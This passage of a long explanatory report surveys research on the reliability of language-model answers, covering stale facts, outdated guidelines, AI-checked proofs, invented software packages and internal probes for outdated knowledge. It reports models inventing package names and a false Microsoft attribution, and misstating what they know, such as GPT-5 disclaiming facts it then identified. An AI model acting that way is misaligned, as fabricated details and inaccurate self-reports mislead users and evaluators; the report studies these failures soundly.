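Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment isolates the effect of rarity best, because it changed the number of relevant documents and kept the questions the same. Mallen and colleagues' test comes close, because it compared subjects of varying fame using facts that were nearly all fixed. However, it measured fame by page views, which reflect interest in a subject and not how often each fact about it is repeated. Even a famous person's biography contains details that hardly anybody repeats.

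Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnamese wards provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of change, because it compared facts of the same kind. Most other comparisons of fixed and changing facts, including MuLan and FreshQA, did not match the two groups for rarity, so rarity could explain part of the gaps they found.

None of these studies varied both properties together. A test might ask about famous and obscure officials, including some in each group who had left office since the model's cutoff. Even then, the two properties would be hard to separate completely, because a recent change makes the new answer rare. On the day a minister resigns, thousands of pages name the old minister and only a few name the new one. Phan and Nguyen gave a similar explanation for why the old Vietnamese map persisted.

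Obscurity and change also create risk at different times. A model is likely to get an obscure person's birthday wrong on the day it is released, and just as likely a year later. It will probably name the holder of a well-known office correctly at first, but its answer becomes less reliable as the months pass. A user can often judge how obscure a subject is without knowing the answer, but has to check a current source to find out whether the answer has changed.

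## Are rules and procedures safe to trust?

The best evidence that people can trust AI with rules comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct.

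In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so only the computer check was new. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. People have found the theorem much harder to get right. In 1908, the first year of a large cash prize, they produced 621 incorrect proofs, and Wiles needed a year to repair a gap that a reviewer found in his first version.

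On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An average result used roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and special cases of another 27% as solved. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results.

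### Why checking helps

One wrong step can ruin a proof, so a long proof requires very high reliability at each step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 100-step proof would be correct only about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step proof almost never. But if a program rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, the finished proof can be correct even though the model made many mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude also seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while looking for new results.

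Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

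Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean itself.

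The Lean code in OpenAI's release needs more careful reading. Buzzard writes on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

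An everyday explanation rarely comes with such a check. No program can verify a chatbot's account of how to appeal a parking fine, and the user usually sees the model's first attempt. The published mathematics also includes only the successes. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had results for about 9% of them. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but a chatbot user gets an answer whether or not the attempt succeeded.

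Mathematics also avoids some problems that are common elsewhere, because its theorems don't expire and a proof contains few facts that the model has to memorise rather than derive. An ordinary set of instructions can fail because a rule has changed, the model misapplies a rule it can state, a calculation goes wrong, or a name or number is false.

### Rules that have changed

Clinical guidelines are rules that medical societies revise from time to time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the TempoMed-Bench test, built from 721 differences between older and newer versions of guidelines. The researchers collected more than 20,000 guideline articles, then used language models to link successive versions by the same organisation and find recommendations that had changed.

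For each difference, they wrote a multiple-choice question with five options: the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible recommendations that appeared in neither version, and "I don't know". The table shows how often four of the models chose each option.

| Model | Current | Superseded | In neither version | "I don't know" or invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
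| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the superseded one 84% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did so 63% of the time, and picking at random among the three wrong recommendations would give 33%. Most of the models' errors were therefore outdated recommendations, which are hard for a patient to spot because they were once official advice.

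The 15% applies only to advice that has changed. The test has no questions about unchanged guidelines, so it doesn't show how much the changes hurt accuracy. Language models wrote the questions and checked the extracted differences, and some of the questions or differences may be wrong.

Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because the training text mentions newer guidelines less often. If so, a 2010 revision has had time to displace the older advice, but a 2024 revision may not have. That would also explain why these models usually preferred the current rule, while the models that Phan and Nguyen tested on Vietnam's 2025 reform usually gave the old province.

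Sometimes a user needs the old rule, for example to judge whether a doctor acted correctly in 2018. Guan and colleagues repeated the questions but asked what the older guideline had recommended, changing only the year. Accuracy was just 25–54% of what it had been for current guidelines. GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7%. (The first figure is higher than in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid replies and "I don't know".)

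This result means that models often fail to give an earlier guideline's recommendation, not that they give patients outdated advice half the time. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may have erased the older advice from the models. Another possibility is that the models retain both versions but give too little weight to the year in the question.

Another experiment tested whether models could identify when the advice had changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, a model had to say whether it agreed with the old recommendation and whether it agreed with the new one. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no clear pattern. The standard is demanding, though, because each case needs 54 answers. If one wrong answer breaks the pattern, a model with a 95% chance of getting each answer right, independently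 of the others, would show the correct pattern only about 6% of the time.

Software developers change rules too. A library is a collection of ready-made code, and its developers may rename, replace or remove the commands that programmers use to access it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 25–38% of the models' calls to eight Python libraries were deprecated, meaning that the developers advise against using them and may remove them. Deprecated code often still runs, so these figures don't measure how many programs failed.

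The newest command can also be wrong, because many programs run on older versions of a library. GitChameleon 2.0 tests for this with programming problems that each specify a version. Leading models solved only 48–51% of them, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind*. One problem in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) asks for a mathematical function that newer versions of the PyTorch library provide directly. Programmers using an older version have to get it from another library, SciPy. A coding assistant failed this problem even though it could search the web for the right command.

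*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of an earlier set of 116 such problems, even when one correct program in ten attempts was enough. Newer models write much better code in general, but even a model that reasons better can't deduce which name a developer chose for a command.

### A correct definition, wrongly applied

A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the mistake when asked.

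Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models can define a concept but fail to use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They then asked the models to recognise examples of each concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

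The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the models still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. On yes-or-no questions about recognising examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the raw error rate so that guessing would score 1.

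Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such failures undermine exams as a test of what a model understands. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*, because only a person who has understood the concept will get them all right. More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid:

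f: X → {0, 1}

A keystone set of questions works for people if none of the misunderstandings people actually have would lead them to answer every question correctly. The same questions are certain to work for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If they don't, a model can answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the false fronts of Potemkin villages.

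The framework assumes that people who can define a concept correctly also understand it, which seems too generous. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but miss it in a friend's story, and a person who knows what a sonnet is may write a bad one. Some of the answer key also depends on judgement. The psychology examples came from Reddit posts by people who wondered whether they were overreacting, and experts decided which biases each post showed. A model marked wrong on such a post might simply have disagreed with the experts.

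The rates also varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at recognising examples but tied for the worst at editing them. All seven models are now well behind the leading ones, so current chatbots probably fail less often. Even so, a good explanation of a tax rule is weak evidence that the model has applied the rule correctly to somebody's tax return.

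### The right method, the wrong sum

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than a day after releasing them because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Buzzard's post on Xena notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research mathematics. These counts include only errors found in the first four days.

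The same slip in everyday arithmetic can do as much damage. The mortgage formula divides by (1 + r)^N − 1. With a plus sign instead of the minus, the monthly payment on a $300,000 loan at 7.21% comes to $1,616 instead of $2,038. A borrower could catch this error without knowing the formula, because $1,616 is less than the first month's interest of $1,802.50 and so would never repay the loan.

A wrong method and a wrong sum need different fixes. A calculator or a short program would fix an addition error like the one Merullo and colleagues saw in a model that had set out its steps correctly. But neither would fix a wrong sign that the model had carried over from its own method. To catch that, the user needs to check the result separately, for example by comparing the payment with the interest.

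### Particulars inside a procedure

Most practical instructions mix rules with particulars. Suppose a programmer asks how to keep a password out of a JavaScript program and load it from a separate file. A correct answer might use `dotenv`, a widely used package (a library that other programmers can install). JavaScript programmers usually get packages from an online registry called npm. The answer would then contain these parts:

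| Part of the answer | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Store the password in a separate file | Rule | The reason applies to any program, since people share code |
| Use `npm install` to add a package | Rule | npm's instructions |
| The package is called `dotenv` | Particular | The npm registry |
| The version number to install | Particular | The registry, on the day of installation |
| Load the file before running code that needs the password | Rule | It follows from the order in which a program runs |
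| The command is `config`, and its setting for the file's location is `path` | Two particulars | The documentation for the installed version |
| Don't share the password file with the code | Rule | It follows from the purpose of the separate file |

A programmer could work out most of the rules from the purpose of the task, but not that the setting is called `path` rather than `file`, because the package's developers chose the name. If a model gets each of the four particulars right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

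*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) shows that a model can give sound general advice while inventing the particulars. It asked 17 models how to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that doesn't exist, and 16 went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, sample code, a list of settings and a version for the programming language TypeScript. Every line that mentioned the package was invented, but the model also gave the programmer sound advice not to share the password file.

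MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, but when asked about another invented package, `@secure-io/sanitize`, it attributed the package to Microsoft. The false attribution makes the mistake more dangerous, because a programmer who trusts Microsoft has less reason to look the package up.

Both questions included a false package name, which makes them a harsh test. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls a hallucination *induced* when the prompt names the false package and *natural* when the model introduces it unprompted. The paper also counts packages that first appeared after a model's training cutoff.

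Natural hallucinations are common too, at least in older and smaller models. The largest study, by Spracklen and colleagues, collected more than a million package recommendations from 16 models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, and that the models invented 205,474 different names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a rate of 24.7% in a later test of eight models, some with only 1 to 8 billion parameters. The highest rate was 63.1%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model writing Rust.

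Even these figures depend on how the researchers counted the parts of a programming language's standard library. These parts come with the language, so nobody needs to install them and they don't appear in the package registry. Counting them as invented would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

The rate is much lower in code from ordinary conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code that chatbots wrote for real users and found that 21 of 606 different JavaScript package names, or 3.5%, were invented. This figure counts each name once, whereas Spracklen and colleagues counted every recommendation. The paper reports signs of improvement in a sample from newer models, where no invented name appeared more than once. But 21 of the 325 names in that sample, or 6.5%, were invented, so the evidence for improvement is mixed.

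Names that appeared in hundreds of pieces of code were never invented, and 13 of the 21 invented names in the main sample appeared only once. That fits the pattern for birthdays. A single answer can mix real and invented names. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B recommended packages for working with a weather centre's tools, including two real ones, `cffi` and `iris`, and two false ones, `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`.

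An invented package normally causes an error when the programmer tries to install it, but attackers can register names that models often invent and attach malicious code, so the installation succeeds. Software can catch names that aren't in the registry, and *PackMonitor* does this while the model is writing. Package names can be checked by software, as proofs can in Lean, because a program can look up or compute the right answer, but a wrong dose in otherwise sound medical instructions triggers no error message.

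### Why benchmark scores can't settle it

Comparing a model's scores on reasoning and factual recall is a poor test of the popular claim that rules are safer to trust than facts, because the result depends on which questions are chosen. A model might get 95% on a school mathematics exam and 65% on obscure facts, which would seem to support the claim. Easy facts and unsolved mathematics problems would give the opposite result. Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, while OpenAI's model produced results for only about 9% of the open problems it attempted.

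Recall and reasoning questions have no common scale of difficulty. The people who compile a test decide how hard it is, and they often remove questions that current models find easy. A test designed this way will make models look poor at whatever it measures, whether recall or reasoning. Scores are also hard to compare because a guess on a five-option medical question has a 20% chance of being right, while a guess at a person's birthday has almost none, and only some tests let a model abstain.

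Human performance doesn't provide a scale either, because people and models find different things hard. A mathematics problem and a factual question that the same share of people get right may not be equally hard for a model. Most people can't remember a 13-digit product code, for example, and don't have the patience for a long multiplication. Mancoridis and colleagues make a related point about exams, which rely on the mistakes people tend to make.

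Measuring a question's difficulty by the share of models that get it wrong would be circular, because rules and particulars of equal difficulty would then have equal error rates by definition.

A fair test would need to match rules and particulars on something other than difficulty, such as how often the model has seen each one. Researchers could control this by teaching the model things that nobody has written about before. For example, they could invent a town whose library doubles its fines after 30 days (a rule) and opened on May 4, 1911 (a particular). They would put each fact into the training text one, ten or a hundred times, then ask for the opening date, the rule itself and the fines in new cases. For some towns, later documents would change the rule or correct the date. TempoMed-Bench uses part of this idea by changing only the year in a question and keeping the medicine the same.

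This would show whether a model needs fewer mentions to learn a rule than a specific fact, and whether stating the rule is easier than applying it. It would reveal less about rules like those of algebra, which a model can practise on millions of examples, or about how often users have problems.

To compare how reliable models are on rules and on particulars in real use, researchers could take a random sample of real questions and split each answer into separate claims. One group of experts would label each claim as a rule or a particular without knowing whether it was right, and another group would check it against current sources. Researchers wouldn't need to match the claims for difficulty, because the questions would be as hard as the ones people actually ask. Comparing rules and particulars within the same answer would also hold the topic, the model and the user's wording constant.

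To test whether the label itself matters, the researchers would also record whether each claim had changed since the training cutoff and roughly how common it was in the training text. About 700 claims of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy. In practice they would need more, because one misunderstanding can make several claims in the same answer wrong.

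## Can a model tell that one of its answers has gone out of date?

A model can name the wrong football coach because it never learned who coaches the club, or because it learned the name of a coach who has since left. In the first case, the answer often comes with signs of uncertainty, since the training text didn't make any one name much more probable than the rest. An outdated answer often lacks those signs, because the training text may have repeated the old coach's name thousands of times, and a departure after the training cutoff doesn't change the model's weights.

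### Noticing a missing fact

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could predict if their answers were correct. In one test, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, the researchers trained a model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly without seeing any proposed answer. Both methods separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The second method, trained on trivia, partly carried over to arithmetic, code and story completion, but its estimates there were poorly calibrated.

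Kadavath and colleagues also compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the estimates partly reflected what each model had learned and not just how hard a question looked.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later found part of the mechanism behind this using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into many simpler patterns. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One pattern was active mainly on known names, such as LeBron James, and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

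Changing these patterns changed the answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller Gemma model, it declined nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing that pattern made it decline far fewer questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

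The "unknown" pattern was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, so a model can detect when a name is new to it. But the name of a club such as Paris Saint-Germain stays familiar when the club changes its coach, so this signal doesn't show that the coach has left.

Pęzik and colleagues found that many models decline questions about events after their cutoff, at least when told they may answer "I don't know". Grok-4 declined 6.5% of questions about earlier events and 77% of those about later ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of those about later ones. Smaller or less cautious models usually guessed. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 declined only 12.6% of questions about later events, and GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%.

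Some of those questions included a date, such as one about a shooting outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Developers may train a model to decline questions about dates past its declared cutoff, so the date alone may have triggered some of the refusals. A question about who coaches a club usually includes no date, and the model can give an older answer it learned in training.

### Searching a model's internal signals for change

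*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* examines whether a model's internal signals indicate that a fact has changed since the model's cutoff. The researchers used dated records from Wikidata to write 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts. Each query asked who held a position or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners.

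They gave the queries to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A fact counted as changed for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff differed from the holder in April 2026. The table shows four kinds of wrong answer from Llama-2, whose cutoff was September 2022.

| Query | Llama-2's answer | Right answer | Kind of error | Number of such errors |
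|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro | Changed fact; answer was right at the cutoff | 165 |
| Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Changed fact; answer was out of date before the cutoff | 190 |
| Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić | Changed fact; no record that he held the post | 864 |
| Owner of Dynabook in 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp | Unchanged fact; answer was out of date before the cutoff | 130 |

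Even when a fact had changed, 71% of Llama-2's wrong answers named someone with no record of holding the post. The share was between 52% and 86% for each of the six models. Some of these people may have held the post but be missing from Wikidata. A small model may also never have learned the answer that later expired, so the two kinds of error overlap in practice.

The researchers then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it begins its answer:

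p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the fact has probably changed. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all queries about the same fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't rely on memorised labels.

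A probe could also score well just by using the year in the question, since questions about changed facts mostly concern recent years. With all years included, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers therefore trained and tested it only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. The AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93 across models, averaging 0.87.

Existing methods for catching errors did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56 when averaged over the six models (0.5 is chance). Some measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Others checked whether several generated answers agreed in meaning, and others used probes trained to detect true statements or uncertainty.

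Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty often miss outdated answers because a model can give the same old name confidently every time. A rule that flagged high-entropy answers missed 55% of the answers that, like "Tuchel", named someone who had left before the cutoff. About 31% of these answers had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

The probe had an advantage over the other methods because only it learned from examples labelled as changed or unchanged. Its result shows that the model's internal signals contain information about whether a fact has changed, but not that the model can report this information. None of the methods based on the model's own confidence recovered it.

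### What is the probe detecting?

To check whether the probe was only responding to the names of former office-holders, the researchers compared answers like "Tuchel" for Paris Saint-Germain with answers like "Toshiba" for Dynabook. Both name a past holder, but only in the first group had the fact changed since the cutoff. The probe scored that group higher in all six models.

The probe might also be picking up only the model's uncertainty. To test this, the researchers removed the directions in the internal signals that best predicted correctness and uncertainty, and retrained the probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. A separate probe could tell outdated names from unrecorded ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, although one model had only 18 outdated answers of this kind.

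In another control, the researchers gave identical questions to two models with different cutoffs. The questions were about facts that had changed after the older model's cutoff but before the newer one's. The older model received the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart. The researchers conclude that the wording of the question and the fame of its subject can't explain the scores, because both were the same for both models.

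This control is weaker than it looks. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could have learned to treat the same question differently. The largest comparison used 985 queries, but a fifth of the facts would supply only about 700, so some queries probably concerned facts the probes had been trained on, with opposite labels for the two models.

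It is also unclear how a model could hold any sign of a later change, because its training text can't describe an event that hadn't happened yet. The text may contain clues, such as an approaching election, a coach's losing streak or an announced retirement. Some of the text may also be newer than the stated cutoff. The experiments don't show which of these the probe uses, but it worked better on facts that people often write about with dates. The researchers counted how often the holders' names appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in a large public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

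### Predicting change from a fact's history

Some facts change so often that nobody needs to look inside a model to suspect that its answer is old. The researchers built a baseline from the *hazard rate*, the expected number of changes per year:

s = 1 − exp(−rate × years since cutoff)

The rate is the number of changes recorded before the model's cutoff, divided by the number of years on record. If changes come at random and at a constant rate, s is the probability of at least one change since the cutoff. A club that changed coach four times in eight years has a rate of 0.5 a year, so two years after the cutoff, s is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. For a company that changed owner once in 20 years, s is about 10% after the same two years.

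The baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, higher than the average for any method based on uncertainty or correctness. The probe reached 0.905 on the same queries. It also did better on each type of fact, from head coaches (0.920 against 0.810) to owners (0.808 against 0.652). These figures exclude the 8% of queries about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. The rate is zero for those facts, so the baseline gives them all the same score and does no better than chance, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.777.

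The gap may overstate how much the model's internal signals add to public information, because the formula treats a governor who has just taken office like one whose term ends next month. A forecast that used election dates, contracts and time already spent in the post might narrow the gap.

The researchers also simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers against a reliable source, and compared ways of choosing which to check.

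| How the system chose | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement in meaning between repeated answers | 24% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word of the answer | 45% |
| Hazard rate | 49% |
| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 63% |

Entropy does much better here than its near-chance AUROC would suggest, possibly because it is high for invented names, which puts them among the first answers to check, but low for confident outdated answers. A second experiment, on four of the models, supports this explanation. It counted only errors in which the model named a real holder. With the same 20% budget, the probe caught 66% of those errors, while the best method based on uncertainty or correctness caught 34%.

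In the simulation, every checked query received the right answer. A real system would have to get that answer from a search tool or database, and either could fail. The probe needs access to the model's internal signals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Anyone can roughly estimate the hazard rate using only the fact's history and the model's cutoff.

### Why lower confidence on changing facts isn't enough

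MuLan found that models are less confident about changing facts than fixed ones. This is consistent with confidence failing to identify outdated answers in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, because the two studies made different comparisons. MuLan compared football clubs with capitals, while the other study compared facts that are all likely to change, such as one team's coach with another's.

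Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers about club coaches and 90% to each of 100 answers about national capitals. Since its training cutoff, 40 of the clubs have changed coach and no country has moved its capital. Across all 200 answers, low confidence predicts change with an AUROC of 0.81, because every changed fact has lower confidence than every capital. Among the coaches alone, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because the model gives the 40 outdated names and the 60 current ones the same confidence.

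The kind of fact therefore gives a base rate, the share of such facts likely to have changed after a given time, but doesn't identify which ones have changed. A label such as EverGreenQA's "changing" has the same limit. The hazard rate is more specific because it uses each fact's own history, but two clubs with the same history still get the same score.

### When the model also holds the newer answer

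Models sometimes give an outdated answer even though they have also learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* examined four open models to find where the preference for the older office-holder arises. The researchers copied the internal signals at one layer from a run on a question with a date into a run on the same question without one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72–85% of cases, so the newer name was available and the model's processing of the date had determined whether it gave that name.

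The researchers also trained a probe to pick out such cases before the model answered, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. This is consistent with the better result for changed facts, because every question in this set concerned a post whose holder had changed, so detecting that a fact had changed would not help. The probe had to detect that the model held both names and would choose the older one.

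### Knowing what year it is

The formula for s needs the number of years since the cutoff. A chatbot that treats its cutoff as the present would set this number to zero, so every fact would seem current. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measures which year a model treats as the present in two ways. The first is to ask the model. The second is to give it openings such as "In 2019 there" and "In 2031 there", and find the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more probable than "was" or "were".

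In 13 pretrained models, the current year implied by verb tense was within about 10 months of the training cutoff on average. Models learn this from ordinary text, which mostly describes past years in the past tense. When asked directly what year it was, models answered consistently only after *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of good responses, and their answers depended on the years in those examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, the model gave the current year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

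A system prompt had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters to use a year in its system prompt, then tested it with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year correctly 94.6% of the time but used matching verb tenses only 1.7% of the time. Among larger models, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 always stated the given year but used matching tenses only 1% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter version used matching tenses 53% of the time.

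Most of those years are far from the real date, so the test is harder than telling a chatbot that a year has passed. Verb tense is also a narrow measure, and the study didn't test whether it affects a model's confidence in old facts. But the study shows that a chatbot can state today's date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still reflect the date of its training text.

To work out how much time has passed, a model also needs its training cutoff, which models often misstate. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but Pęzik and colleagues estimated late 2024, which matches the developer's date. A model that relied on the earlier date would overestimate the age of its knowledge by about a year.

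### Claims to know, and what models know

People who test models' financial forecasts often ask a model to "predict" past prices. This is a fair test only if the model doesn't already know those prices, so testers need to know which dates its knowledge covers. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's own statements can show which dates those are. They collected 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026: economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

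Each model was first asked to choose the right value from three or four options. In a separate question, each option paired a value with a statement that the model either knew the answer or was guessing. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would give no advantage. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

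| Model | Right overall | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. On the 1,340 facts where its accuracy was 76%, the share it claimed to know works out to about 45%, still far below that accuracy. For instance, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then picked the right one, $55.51.

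"I don't know" may still be a reasonable reply when such a question is asked without answer options. Recognising a price among four options is easier than recalling it to the cent, and the largest gaps between what models knew and what they claimed to know were for share prices. The claims were also informative, since every model was more accurate on facts it claimed to know. But a tester who kept only the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know would keep many whose outcomes the model could already identify.

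GPT-5 was much better than Llama 3.3 70B at recognising where its knowledge ended. GPT-5's accuracy and the rate at which it claimed knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, and it disclaimed knowledge of nearly all 231 later facts. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge at a high rate for another seven quarters.

Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume it was the end of the month before each event. GPT-5 then claimed to already know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also made far fewer such claims with no loss of accuracy, although DeepSeek-V3.2 made more. A date in the prompt can therefore change a model's claims about its knowledge without changing that knowledge.

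Answers to these questions can't go out of date, because each question names a month and the figure first published for that month doesn't change. The questions test whether a model recognises that it never learned a figure. If GPT-5 were asked for "the inflation rate" with no month, it would know an old figure it could give, and its good record of saying it doesn't know the figures for later months might not help.

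### Larger models and other kinds of facts

The best evidence on expired answers comes from six models with no more than 9 billion parameters. Judging by the published counts, none of them answered more than 23% of the 3,511 queries correctly. A leading model would have learned far more of the original answers, so a larger share of its errors might be confident and out of date. It is not known whether its internal signals would also give a clearer warning.

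The four types of fact are also narrow, so the researchers added 14 more, in areas such as politics, sports, honours and corporate structure. When they trained the probe on 17 types and tested it on the one left out, the average AUROC was 0.82. Training on the original four and testing on the 14 new ones gave 0.79. The signal therefore extends beyond coaches and prime ministers, but it is weaker for types of fact the probe wasn't trained on.

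All 18 types still concern a named person, organisation or title with start and end dates in Wikidata. None covers rules that change over time, such as medical guidelines, legislation and software commands, which the researchers list as future work. These would be harder to label because a revised guideline may change one dose and leave the rest in force, so part of an answer can go out of date while the rest stays correct.

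## How should a model's confidence depend on the kind of claim?

Even if a model can't identify which of its answers are out of date, it can state lower confidence in the kinds of answers that often go out of date. The usual calibration test doesn't show whether it does this, because the test averages over all kinds of questions. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer, and is right on 95% of questions about lasting rules and 65% of questions about changing facts. On a test with equal numbers of each, it gets 80% right and looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 15 percentage points too low for the rules and 15 points too high for the changing facts.

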